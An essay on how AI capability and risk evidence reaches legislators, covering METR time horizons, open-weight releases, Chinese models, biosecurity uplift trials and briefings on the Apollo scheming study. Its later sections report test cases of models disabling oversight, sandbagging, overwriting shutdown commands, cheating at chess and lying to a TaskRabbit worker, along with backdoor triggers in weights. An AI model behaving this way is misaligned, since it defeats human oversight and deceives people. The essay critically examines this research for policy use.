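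The speed of improvement is better established than any single time horizon estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) redid the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. Plausible errors in those times could move a time horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Doubling every 3.6 months means growing tenfold in a year. A legislator can therefore rely more on the claim that models are improving very fast than on the claim that one of them has reached a time horizon of 27 hours.

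### From test tasks to real work

METR's tasks are self-contained, have clear instructions and mostly come from software and related fields. The same method gave time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that require a model to use a computer by looking at the screen. METR's timings come from people who are new to the task, as a freelancer would be, and someone who already knew the project could often finish much sooner.

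AI companies have begun to publish results from their own work. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing the software that runs finished models. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, work that looked complete sometimes needed substantial correction.

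Naam concludes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks badly overstate what AI can do. He estimates that AI achieves 80% success on real tasks about nine minutes long at Google and 16 minutes long at OpenAI. A projection from benchmark scores gives a figure 33 times OpenAI's, but the exact ratio deserves little trust because METR didn't measure the projected figure and Naam adjusted OpenAI's number himself. The gap at 50% success is easier to explain. OpenAI's results suggest that its agents complete half of the tasks that take people a little under three hours, about a tenth of METR's figure of 27 hours. Naam mentions an estimate that experts may finish METR's tasks up to ten times faster than the people METR timed, which could account for most of that difference.

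Other evidence is consistent with Naam's argument. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tried six models on its own staff's work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, according to Hong (2026) in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* METR also asked models to design new AI tests, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage in MIT Technology Review. Models are weaker at tasks that require judgement and have answers a computer can't check.

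Bengio and colleagues convey this well in one sentence of their summary for policymakers, which says that AI agents can reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. That is close to Claude Opus 4.5's figure at 80% success, which is more useful for most decisions than the nearly five hours that made headlines. The word "some" also makes clear that the claim doesn't cover all programming tasks of that length. Fox explains the chart in plain language for policy readers in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*. He calls the time horizon a measure of task complexity, which steers readers away from the idea of a machine working unattended.

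80,000 Hours also included the uncertainty range when it covered a separate METR study. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez gives the study's headline finding, that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, but adds that METR thinks the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. She also says that Anthropic removed much of the supporting evidence from the public version.

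The right success rate depends on what a legislator is deciding. A 50% time horizon is close to useless for a bill that lets an agency use AI to process benefit claims, and members should ask for error rates on real claims instead. For a bill on cyberattacks, a 50% success rate may be alarmingly high, because an attacker can try again after a failure. The growth rate matters most for a rule that will take 18 months to come into force, because time horizons would be about 32 times longer by then if the trend continued.

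### Why a failed test does not prove a model safe

A model that fails a test may still be able to do the task. METR usually gives a model six attempts at a task, and a model that succeeds 39% of the time would fail all six about one time in twenty. Six failures therefore can't rule out a fairly high success rate. Even a low success rate can matter. If an attack works in 1% of attempts, someone who tries it 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, assuming the attempts are independent.

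Results also depend on the software and settings used to test the model. METR has to choose the software that lets a model use tools, adjust that software on a small set of practice tasks and limit how much text the model may produce. A tester who does this badly will measure the setup as much as the model. After release, users may find better tools or retrain the model, so the old result no longer describes what people are using.

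A model may also be able to tell a test from real use. Bengio and colleagues report that this has become more common, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. METR had to consider this when it tested GPT-5 in 2025. According to its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), METR used AI to review the model's written reasoning and concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. The review also found many cases of cheating, which would have made the model look more capable than it was. METR expected that extending this approach to more capable models would take considerable work.

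Advisers' papers often leave legislators unprepared for these problems. Fathom compared ways to stop a dangerous model but did not address how a tester would establish that a model is dangerous, and the Federation of American Scientists summarised an experiment without giving its size.

A legislator who knew this would be wary of any clause that exempts a developer because its model failed a capability test. A bill could require developers to report the number of attempts, the tools and time the model had, whether they switched off its safeguards for the test, and how they checked for deliberate underperformance. The independent verifiers in the FRONTIER Act could ask for the same information without any new science. A bill could also reasonably require another test whenever a developer makes a large change to a model or its tools.

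### What an open-weight release makes irreversible

When a developer keeps a model on its own computers, it can refuse a request, close an account, fix a fault quickly or withdraw the model. Once it publishes the weights, anyone can copy them, and neither the developer nor a government can recall the copies. Users can also retrain the model on a fairly small set of examples so that it stops refusing dangerous requests, at a tiny fraction of the original training cost. This is why open models come up so often in the debate about AI and bioterrorism.

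The emergency powers that legislators have been considering are weaker against open-weight models because a release cannot be undone. The Commerce Secretary could use the FRONTIER Act to order a company to stop offering a model, but the order would not remove the weights from computers around the world. The British amendment that ControlAI helped draft would let a minister shut down data centres in an emergency, but the weights could keep running abroad. Any test that might lead to a ban on an open-weight model therefore has to happen before release.

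The benefits of release are lasting too. A hospital can run an open-weight model without sending patient records to anyone, and outside researchers can study how the model works. A company that builds a product on downloaded weights doesn't have to worry that the developer will raise the price or withdraw the model.

### How far open models lag behind

The harm a release could do depends partly on how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones, because that gap is the time society has to prepare before a new ability becomes available without restrictions. Two recent estimates of the gap seem to disagree. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka put the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind the best public closed models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on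 cyber* (October 2026) estimated a gap about twice as long.

Raschka used broad benchmark scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis, while Epoch AI looked only at cybersecurity. Both estimates can be right, because a developer can catch up on general knowledge and programming while remaining behind on breaking into networks. The estimates also describe different dates, and one strong release in between can shorten the gap by months. Neither measures how far open models are behind the systems that companies have built but not released, and that gap could be considerably larger.

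A lag of a few months can mean a large difference in ability. If abilities grew at the pace of METR's time horizons, the best closed model could handle tasks about 1.8 times as long as the best open one with a three-month lag, and 3.5 times as long with a lag of six and a half months. Cybersecurity skills may not follow that trend, but the calculation shows why "a few months behind" is too vague for a law.

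A legislator deciding how quickly hospitals and power companies must fix newly discovered software flaws should use the cybersecurity estimate. It suggests that these organizations would have about half a year after a new hacking ability appears in a closed model before it appears in one that anyone can download. A legislator worried about American companies' dependence on Chinese models should use the broad estimate instead.

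### The House chairs' report on Chinese models

On November 20, 2026, two Republican committee chairs, Andrew Garbarino of the House Homeland Security Committee and John Moolenaar of the House Select Committee on China, published a report on American companies' use of Chinese AI models. The report followed a seven-month investigation and made 12 recommendations, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. The chairs want to ban Chinese models from federal systems and federal contract work, remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and stop federal cybersecurity grants from paying for them.

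Their report is strongest on why companies choose these models. Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, gave the committees documents and briefings. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026), a Lawfare analysis, reports that all three said they choose models on performance, cost, speed and flexibility. The investigators also used data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to different models. In August, 60% of the tokens in American requests through the service went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. The chairs point out that the figure leaves out companies that run models on their own computers. But OpenRouter's customers may also be unusually keen to shop around for cheap models, so the figure could be too high for the economy as a whole.

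According to the report, American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones, but this compares prices for models that companies use over the internet. Uren notes that the chairs did not work out the cost to a company of running an open-weight model itself, including chips, electricity and engineers. Without that figure, Congress can't estimate what a ban would cost companies that run their own models.

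The chairs' account of the security risk changed during the investigation. When it began in April, Moolenaar told Jones (2026), in *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*, that the Chinese models "introduce hidden vulnerabilities". By July, the House Committee on Homeland Security had quoted a more measured letter to DoorDash, which accepted that companies had practical reasons to use Chinese models and called for safeguards suited to the risk. The November report warns that models may acquire functions that ordinary security checks would miss. Uren calls this part "a bit handwavy" and says the same is probably true of any AI system.

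A fuller technical account would have separated the ways a company can use a Chinese model. If the company uses the developer's app or sends requests to the developer's servers, its data reach a company subject to Chinese law. The China committee raised this concern in 2025, when it alleged that DeepSeek's app "siphons data back" to China, as The Japan Times' *DeepSeek poses ‘profound’ security threat, U.S. house panel claims* (2025) reported. If the company downloads the weights and runs them on its own servers, the developer normally receives no data. Moolenaar blurred this distinction in April when he said that Chinese companies could hand over data they collect from Airbnb and Anysphere, a claim quoted in Business Standard's *US lawmakers probe Chinese AI firms over exploitation, security risks*.

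Downloaded weights carry a different risk because training may have taught the model to misbehave in rare circumstances, such as writing insecure code only when a prompt contains a certain phrase. DoorDash told the committees that it checks model files with cryptographic hashes, allows only secure file formats and treats everything the model produces as untrusted. A hash is a digital fingerprint that shows whether anyone has altered a file since its publication, but it can't show what the developer trained the model to do. Secure formats stop a file from running hidden programs when someone opens it, but they don't protect against what the model learned in training either. Only treating the outputs as untrusted guards against that.

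A legislator who understood these differences could write a more precise ban. It could focus its rules on sensitive data on apps and servers under Chinese control, and limit what a model run from downloaded weights may do without a human or another program checking its work. A complete ban might still make sense for the most sensitive systems, because nobody can reliably rule out hidden behaviour.

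The ban would also need to define a Chinese model. Anysphere built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and disclosed this only after release. If the ban covers only models released by Chinese companies, a contractor could keep using a Chinese model that an American firm has retrained and renamed. If it covers every descendant, contractors will have to trace the history of each model they use, and suppliers may not disclose it. Anysphere told the committees it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of geopolitical risk, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. SpaceX, which bought Cursor in August, develops the Grok models, so it also has a commercial reason to switch.

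The chairs also propose an American alternative, a national initiative that would support open-weight models with public computing power, shared testing facilities and "lawful access" to American frontier models for training. Such access would probably mean distillation with the original developer's permission. The initiative would have to help American open-weight models catch up. Raschka put the best of them, Amazon's Ergo, about six months behind the closed frontier and the best Chinese one about three months behind. A company that switched from the Chinese model to the American one today would lose about three months of progress.

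However, releasing an American open-weight model is just as irreversible as releasing a Chinese one. If the initiative succeeded, criminals and foreign governments could download its models and remove their safeguards. Congress could reduce this risk by providing public computing power only on the condition that models pass tests before release and that the results are open to independent review. The shared testing facilities could run those tests if Congress funds the facilities before the first model is ready.

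## How a research finding changes on its way to a legislator

Publishing test results helps only if they reach legislators, and a result may pass through several intermediaries first. At each step someone has to leave things out, usually because the next reader is short of time.

### From the experiment to the bill

Typically, researchers write a paper about their experiment, a journalist or think tank describes the paper, an advocate or staffer turns the description into a briefing, and a drafter turns the briefing into a clause in a bill.

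People often drop the test conditions, the comparison group, the uncertainty or the date when they pass a research finding on. The test conditions include what the researchers told the model to do. Readers need the comparison group to see what people could have done without AI, the uncertainty to see how far chance could have moved the result, and the date to know which models the finding describes.

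News reports tend to omit the test conditions because a model's behaviour makes a better story than the set-up that produced it. A policy paper may make a firm claim and cite a hedged finding in a footnote to support it. A briefing has little room for numbers. A bill has almost no room for uncertainty, since it either imposes a duty or doesn't, and it may stay in force long after developers have replaced the models that prompted it.

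A well-known story about GPT-4 lost important details of the test as people repeated it. OpenAI reported that the model had tried to hire a worker through TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, to solve a puzzle designed to keep out bots, and had lied to the worker by posing as a blind person. The New York Times later used the story in an article about how AI could destroy humanity. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) points out that people who repeat the story seldom mention that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and operated the web browser for the model. The model did produce the lie, but it acted much less independently than the usual retelling suggests.

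Some invented numbers show how quickly such losses add up. Suppose each hand-over keeps a caveat 70% of the time. The chance that it survives all four is:

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.24

If a study has four caveats, on average only about one reaches the bill. For a caveat to have a 70% chance of reaching the bill, it would need about a 91% chance of being kept at each hand-over.

Real hand-overs are less mechanical than this. A caveat in a paper's first paragraph is more likely to survive than one in an appendix, and an adviser who opens the original paper can recover everything that was lost. Reading the source for the one or two findings that a bill depends on may therefore help more than small improvements at every step.

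### A policy paper's evidence on bioterrorism

In 2023 GovAI published *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, a policy paper which argued that some future models may be too dangerous to release with open weights, partly because they could help people make biological weapons. Later that year, a pseudonymous critic followed up the paper's citations on this point in an essay.

For each source, the critic asked whether people could have found the same help on the internet or in a textbook. The critic also asked whether would-be attackers were stopped mainly by a lack of information or by a lack of materials, equipment and practical skill. A model adds little danger if a search engine would help just as much, or if attackers mainly lack something other than information.

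Some sources were background on what AI can do in chemistry and had little bearing on either question. Others were statements from AI companies. Anthropic reported that, after more than 150 hours of testing with experts, it believed a model without safeguards could help an attacker work faster than the internet alone would, but it published no data. Another source was an overview that concluded the risks were largely speculative.

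Only one source was an experiment that tried to test the danger directly. Its researchers asked three groups of students without advanced scientific training to use chatbots to find out how someone might cause a pandemic. The chatbots gave relevant answers, but no group tried the same task with only a search engine, so the experiment could not show whether the chatbots had added anything. The overview and policy papers from other organisations also cited this experiment. A staffer who checked several of these documents might have mistaken repeated citations of one classroom exercise for a growing body of evidence.

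While the critic was writing, a team with some of the same members released a second experiment, which also had no internet-only group. One of its authors replied to the essay, saying that the team had discussed such a group and decided against it, and agreeing that the results did not show that current open models significantly increased the risk. The author still defended the argument about future models, which could act as cheap expert tutors and answer follow-up questions that a textbook can't. The author explained that the team ran the experiment partly because policy readers would find the point less clear in a paper that contained only expert opinions. That motive is understandable, but policymakers can easily mistake a vivid demonstration of a point for a test of whether it is true.

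A co-author of the GovAI paper called the criticisms of its biological sources and of how strongly it had conveyed the case valid. Other readers objected that the critic had misdescribed the paper. It did not recommend banning any existing model, and a footnote made clear that it was not claiming existing models were already too risky. It proposed that developers assess each model and withhold the weights if the risks outweighed the benefits. The critic's essay was about lost caveats, but it had itself dropped one when it summarised the paper as a case for banning powerful open models. The critic admitted having paid too little attention to the difference between present and future models.

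Another objection was that biosecurity researchers can't publish some of their evidence because it might help an attacker. The critic answered that people who want a law based on secret evidence have to be especially careful with the evidence they do show. The essay also blamed the weak evidence on a shared funder, a claim several readers disputed.

The critic was right about the missing comparison group, and both authors who replied largely accepted the criticism of the evidence. But an experiment without a comparison group gives no more support to the claim that chatbots are harmless than to the claim that they are dangerous.

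### Trials with a comparison group

Researchers have since run the missing comparison several times. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists the trials, which concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The early trials were small. A 2024 trial of 15 teams found no significant difference between teams that had a chatbot as well as the web and teams that had only the web. A 2025 laboratory pilot had only five people in each group.

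Two larger studies from February 2026 seem to contradict each other. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, 57 people with no background in biology worked on computer-based problems and had up to 13 hours for the longest ones. Those with AI models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet.

In the other study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 beginners eight weeks in a laboratory to complete tasks that together represent the work of making a virus. They randomly assigned participants to have access to either the internet alone or the internet and the leading AI models of the time. They announced their main measure in advance, and the scientists who judged the results did not know which group each participant was in. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed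 all the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

An easy summary, "AI doesn't help beginners in the lab", would overstate the result, because the trial had only nine successes and could not measure the effect precisely. The 95% confidence interval runs from about a quarter of the internet group's completion rate to 2.6 times that rate. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, and an analysis that Hong and colleagues added afterwards estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is good evidence against a very large effect on beginners, but it can't rule out a doubling.

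*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, reconciles the two studies by suggesting that AI helps much more with digital analysis than with physical work. Both studies describe what they measured as "uplift", the gain that people get from using AI. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main term because it doesn't specify a study's design or the exact effect the researchers estimated. "AI gives novices fourfold uplift" and "AI gives no significant uplift" are each true of one study, but a legislator who hears only one of these statements would probably draw the wrong conclusion about the other study.

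The date of the laboratory trial matters at least as much as its size. Developers released four new frontier models while it was running, according to one of its authors, writing for METR (2026). An analysis of the participants' conversations by the non-profit SecureBio and RAND, listed by Homeland Security Newswire in November, found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice. Newer models may well make fewer of these mistakes, so a result from the summer of 2025 is weak reassurance about the models of late 2026. It might be stronger reassurance if a lack of practical skill had been the only obstacle, because better models might then have changed little.

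The same author lists other limits. About 40% of participants never showed the models an image, though doing so might have helped them find out what had gone wrong, so practised users could get more out of the same models. The trial also provides no direct evidence about teams of experts. It cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. The author would like such trials to be run about twice a year, with quicker tests in between. That schedule depends on a company being able to tighten a model's safeguards if a later trial finds a problem, which it can't do once it has published the weights.

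Despite these limits, specialists learned from the result, since most had expected AI to help more. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters' estimates of biological risk moved closer together after they learned the result. They also saw one another's forecasts, so the result may not explain all of the convergence.

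The first retellings of the finding were fairly accurate. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a plain-language summary from the non-profit behind the trial, mentions the wide intervals and calls the result a snapshot of mid-2025. The headline of Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* is alarming, but the article mentions the comparison group and reports how many people succeeded in each group. It also calls the study the first randomised trial of its kind in a laboratory, whereas Hong and colleagues had called it the largest, because the ten-person pilot came earlier.

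Missing comparison groups can also produce false reassurance. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) described a small trial in which beginners planned a biological attack with help from either Beam, the company's new model, or the Chinese model Kimi K3. That is a reasonable way to test whether Beam adds to the danger from a model people can already use. Reflection admits that the result was not statistically significant and covered only one disease agent, but concludes that neither model gives beginners material help. The comparison can't establish that, because two models that helped equally would also have produced similar scores. The trial needed an internet-only group for the same reason as in 2023.

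Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* says the high-stakes warnings about AI and biological weapons rest on limited evidence. That is still fair, though the evidence is much better than when GovAI wrote its policy paper.

### The scheming study in parliamentary briefings

In December 2024 Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, released *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*. Scheming means secretly and strategically pursuing goals that conflict with what people want from the model. García Martínez uses the study in her briefings for ControlAI and recommends it to other campaigners, along with a two-minute video and an article in The Times headlined "'Scheming' ChatGPT tried to stop itself from being shut down".

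In some of the tests, researchers told a model to achieve a goal at all costs, such as making public transport more efficient. The model then came across information suggesting that its developers wanted something else, along with an unethical way to get round the conflict, such as disabling its oversight mechanism. Models sometimes took that step. In another test, a model was warned that it would not be released if it answered more than half of a set of mathematics questions correctly. It then did worse than it had without the warning, and it mentioned the need to underperform in its written reasoning.

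A study showed that five leading models of the time were capable of scheming, but not how often models scheme in ordinary use or whether, without a push, they would adopt goals that lead them to scheme. Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, think much of the research on scheming has this weakness. In their view, a model given two conflicting goals has to disobey one, and its choice sounds sinister mainly because of the story around it. They suggest testing the same conflict with a harmless story, such as a model that is told to recommend one dessert and then learns that another is better. If the model wavered just as much, researchers would have less reason to talk about scheming.

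The explanation given by Summerfield and colleagues has limits. People do give AI agents forceful instructions, and a developer would want a model to leave its oversight alone whatever a user told it. A model that disables its oversight is a safety problem even if it was only following an instruction to succeed at all costs. The researchers also say they take the risk seriously and don't consider scheming impossible or even unlikely in future models.

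García Martínez preserves some of the context. She advises campaigners to explain how AI systems work before they mention scheming, and to correct the serious misunderstanding that a system must be conscious or evil to scheme. Her published advice doesn't mention the instruction to pursue a goal at all costs, although she may explain it in meetings. The headline in The Times also leaves out the instruction, and doesn't make clear that the behaviour occurred in a test.

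A briefing could easily include the missing condition: "When researchers told AI models to pursue a goal at all costs, some tried to switch off their own oversight." That sentence is still alarming, and a parliamentarian could remember it and repeat it in a debate.

Later work offers stronger evidence on some points. Summerfield and colleagues accept a report that OpenAI's o3 model often cheated at chess, because it tried to rewrite the board position in 74% of games. They are more doubtful about the other models in that study, which also counted unexpected moves as possible cheating. In other tests, models sometimes overwrote a command to shut themselves down, even when researchers had told them not to. But METR checked GPT-5 and found it unlikely that the model was deliberately underperforming.

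Summerfield and colleagues could assess only the studies available by July 2025, so their criticism can also go out of date. A briefing in late 2026 that relies on the Apollo study describes two-year-old models, and newer ones may behave better or worse. García Martínez advises campaigners to look out for new studies and keep their examples current.

### How officials read uncertain results

Even if a caveat is kept at every hand-over, the reader still has to give it the right weight. Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, tested this on 400 people, most of whom they met at workshops or offices of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. About a fifth were policymakers, mainly programme officers and mid-level ministry staff. The rest were split almost evenly between researchers and practitioners, such as the banks' operational staff. None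 of these groups was made up of legislators, but people like them often brief senior officials.

In the main experiment, respondents estimated how much a programme, such as cash payments to families, would raise school enrolment. They spread probabilities over a range of possible effects, which showed both what they expected and how sure they were. They then saw results from two imaginary studies. Vivalt and Coville randomly varied whether these results were better or worse than the respondent had expected, and whether they came with narrow confidence intervals, wide ones or none. Finally, respondents gave new estimates.

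Probability theory provides a standard for how far they should have moved:

new estimate = old estimate + *k* × (study result − old estimate)

*k* = variance of old estimate / (variance of old estimate + variance of study result)

Variance measures uncertainty. Suppose an official expects a gain of 2 percentage points and a study finds 5. If the official's estimate and the study are equally uncertain, *k* is one half and the new estimate should be 3.5. If the study's confidence interval is twice as wide, its variance is four times as large, *k* falls to one fifth and the new estimate should be 2.6. An official who ignores confidence intervals would change the estimate by the same amount in both cases.

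Respondents paid too little attention to the width of the intervals and gave more weight to good news than to bad. Vivalt and Coville calculated that these habits would lead a typical respondent who read six studies to expect an effect about 9% larger than the evidence justified, and to consider a range of plausible effects that was 31% too narrow. Policymakers started out more optimistic and more certain than researchers, although they knew less about the programmes. But the groups did not differ significantly in how they misread new evidence. Think-tank researchers who summarise a study may therefore be as likely to underrate its uncertainty as the officials who read the summary.

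The 31% figure makes the evidence for neglect of confidence intervals look stronger than it is. The neglect was statistically significant in only one of three main regressions, though the estimated size of the bias was significant for every group. Many answers were also erratic, and only 55% of respondents' *k* values fell between zero and one, where they should be. People also took some account of uncertainty. When 308 of them divided money between programmes, with a chance that their choice would be carried out, wide intervals reduced the share for cash payments by 8.4 percentage points.

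Reporting the number of participants may be a simple remedy. In a follow-up with 877 online workers, Vivalt and Coville offered study results for sale and described their precision in different ways. For the most precise result, an ideal reasoner would have paid about 40 tokens. Participants offered 22 when they saw a confidence interval and 26 when they saw the equivalent sample size. For the least precise result, the ideal price was 5 tokens, and they offered 17 and 15 respectively. Sample sizes brought their offers closer to the ideal in both cases, though they still undervalued the precise result and overvalued the imprecise one. A legislator may therefore learn more from "four of 77 against five of 76" than from the interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

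Comparison groups may be harder to explain. Nakajima (2021) asked education policymakers in American state and local agencies to choose between studies with different features. They preferred larger studies and ones from places like their own, but had no preference for experiments over observational studies, even though experiments more reliably separate cause from coincidence. If legislators are similar, a briefing should mention the comparison group and explain what it was for.

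These experiments were about schools and development programmes, and officials may read evidence on AI differently. It isn't obvious what counts as good news in a study of AI risk. But there is little sign that officials are indifferent to research. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2020) worked with 2,150 Brazilian municipalities and found that mayors and other officials would pay their own money to learn the results of studies, and changed their beliefs when they did.

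### When simplifying becomes distorting

García Martínez makes a good case for simple briefings, pointing out that a dense argument may be "quickly forgotten". Even an accurate briefing has no effect on the law if nobody remembers it. The trial author who wrote for METR describes the same problem from the researchers' side, where findings come with caveats but policymakers want a clear yes or no.

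This defence justifies leaving out most of a paper, but it doesn't show which parts can be left out. A useful test is whether the missing fact would change the legislator's decision. Leaving it out is simplification if it wouldn't, but if it would, the briefing distorts the finding even when every sentence in it is true.

By this test, the same omission can be harmless in one debate and serious in another.

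| Missing fact | Decision it would probably not affect | Decision it could change |
|---|---|---|
| The 2023 student experiment had no internet-only group | Whether to fund better trials | Whether to ban open-weight models because they make attacks easier |
| The laboratory trial used models from mid-2025 | Whether to pay for a repeat | Whether to relax safeguards on current models |
| Researchers told models to pursue a goal at all costs | Whether to require tests for scheming before release | Whether a ministry should stop using AI models for routine work |
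| The laboratory trial was the largest, not the first | Almost any | None that is obvious |

One weakness of the test is that the person applying it usually wants a particular decision. A campaigner for a ban on open weights could sincerely consider a missing comparison group a minor detail because the danger already seems obvious. It would be safer to ask an informed opponent of the measure which missing fact they would raise first, and to include it.

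Advisers also can't always predict which decision a finding will influence. A parliamentarian who hears about AI scheming in a briefing on testing might cite it a year later in a debate on emergency powers, where a condition omitted from the briefing matters more. Advisers should therefore provide the basic facts about a study in writing, even if they leave most of them out of the conversation.

The details of a study don't take up much space. The laboratory trial, for example, fits into one sentence: "In summer 2025, beginners with AI were no more likely to finish a set of lab tasks than beginners with only the internet, but just nine of 153 people finished, so the trial could have missed a real effect." García Martínez already brings newspaper articles to her meetings, and parliamentarians usually ask to keep them. She could add a half-page note on the Apollo study with the models' names,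 the date and the instructions the researchers gave the models.

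## Whether funders and party loyalties shape what is passed on

Many advisers work for organisations whose donors or political allies want a particular decision. Legislators often try to allow for this by asking who paid for a report, which is useful to know, but they can conclude less from it than people tend to assume.

### What independence means

An organisation's independence depends on who pays for its work, who chooses the questions, and whether it publishes results that its funders or allies dislike. It can be independent in one of these respects but not another. RAND's government clients choose its research questions but are not supposed to determine its findings. A foundation that makes a general grant funds an organisation without choosing its questions. An advocacy group that takes no corporate money may still withhold a finding that would damage its own campaign.

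A funding link shows only who paid. To show that a funder chose the research questions, a critic would need evidence such as a contract, a grant agreement or an account from staff. It is harder still to prove that a funder suppressed research, because the evidence is a paper that was never published or a researcher who lost a job.

The best-known American case is from 2017. New America, a Washington think tank, had received more than $21 million from Google, from Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, and from his family's foundation. The head of its Open Markets team publicly praised a European fine on Google, and New America parted with the team about two months later. New America blamed his conduct, and Google denied any role. The money didn't prevent the statement, but other researchers there may well have been more careful afterward about making similar statements.

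### The science that each party cites

Political allies can narrow what an organisation passes on even if no donor asks for anything. In *Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy* (Science, 2025), Furnas, LaPira and Wang looked for this effect by tracing references to scientific papers in 49,345 documents from congressional committees and 191,118 documents from 121 American think tanks with a clear ideological leaning.

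Documents from left-leaning think tanks were more than five times as likely to cite science as those from right-leaning ones. Documents from Democratic-controlled committees were nearly 1.8 times as likely to do so as those from Republican-controlled committees. These estimates come from logistic regression, which compares odds, so the ratio between the percentages could be smaller. If the fivefold figure is a ratio of odds, and 10% of right-leaning documents cited science, about 36% of left-leaning ones would do so.

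Some committees have more science to cite than others, so Furnas and colleagues also tracked committees whose controlling party changed. When control passed from Republicans to Democrats, a committee's citations to science rose by an average of 196 over the next two-year Congress. This is stronger evidence that party matters because it compares each committee with its own past.

Only 5 to 6% of the cited papers had citations from both sides. Part of the reason is that a paper cited in only one document can't have citations from both. To allow for this, the researchers shuffled the citations at random while keeping the totals for each party and each paper the same. The shuffled data had an overlap of 12 to 13%, more than double the real one. Among papers with at least two think-tank citations, 20.5% had citations from both sides, compared with 50.6% expected by chance.

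For example, the Urban Institute, on the left, and the Employment Policies Institute, on the right, each wrote a document about the minimum wage. Together, the documents cited 62 papers, but only one appeared in both. The Urban Institute cited several papers on how a higher minimum wage affects the distribution of income, while the Employment Policies Institute cited almost exclusively research on jobs and labour supply. A legislator who read only one document would miss half of the trade-off, even if every citation were accurate.

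A long list of references can be as selective as a short one, so the fivefold gap doesn't mean that the left's reports are more balanced. The gap may partly reflect what researchers choose to study, since most American scientists are Democrats. Trust in scientists probably matters too. In a survey of about 3,500 people who work in or around government, 96% of Democrats and 64% of Republicans at least partly trusted scientists to produce unbiased and accurate knowledge.

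The results don't transfer easily to AI. The documents end in 2021 and cover every area of policy. The study also excluded think tanks with centrist, bipartisan or unclear positions, so it probably leaves out much of the research on AI that congressional offices see. The fivefold figure doesn't mean that a conservative think tank's paper on AI must be technically weak.

The study itself illustrates how little a funding link proves. Its funders included two progressive organisations, Tides Advocacy and Data for Progress, and its headline result is favourable to the left. But Furnas and colleagues published their data and code, so a sceptic can rerun the analysis, and their finding on overlap reflects badly on both sides.

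A 2026 follow-up looked at the papers that both parties use. Northwestern University's *Bipartisan-cited science is powerful but rare* reports that these made up 6.7% of 191,244 papers, or about 12,800. The figure is probably a little higher than in the earlier study because the new one pooled committees and think tanks. Nearly 70% of the shared papers were among the most cited 5% in their field and year, compared with about 55% of papers that only one side cited. The shared papers were concentrated in economics, fiscal policy, regulation and health care, with little on climate, inequality, race or gender.

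This is discouraging for AI research. A paper usually takes years to become a standard reference, but a test of an AI model can be out of date within months. Few papers about particular models will have time to become standard references that both parties cite.

### How AI became a party issue

State legislators had not yet divided firmly over AI when Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff surveyed them between late 2021 and early 2022, before ChatGPT existed (*How New Issues Become Polarized*). Of 7,355 legislative offices, 129 responded, or about 2%, so the percentages are rough. About two-thirds of respondents wanted to start regulating AI immediately, with no significant difference between the parties. Large majorities of both parties also called AI's social and ethical risks a major concern.

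The parties agreed less when the questions became more specific. Formal regulation appealed to 67% of Democrats and 38% of Republicans. About half of Democrats thought the risks of police use of AI outweighed the benefits, compared with 18% of Republicans. Republicans also thought it much more important than Democrats did to listen to private companies. But both parties ranked academics and think tanks second among seven possible sources of advice on AI's social and ethical effects.

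Two Colorado bills suggest that the choice of witnesses can matter. A 2021 bill addressed the use of AI in insurance pricing. Ten insurance associations opposed it or asked for major changes, 12 civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it, and no academics testified. The bill passed on a party-line vote. A 2022 bill restricted facial recognition in schools and policing. Six academics supported it, and it won more Republican votes. Jacobson and colleagues think the academics helped. That is plausible, but the second bill mostly restricted public bodies rather than private businesses, which could also explain the Republican votes, and two bills are too few to separate the explanations.

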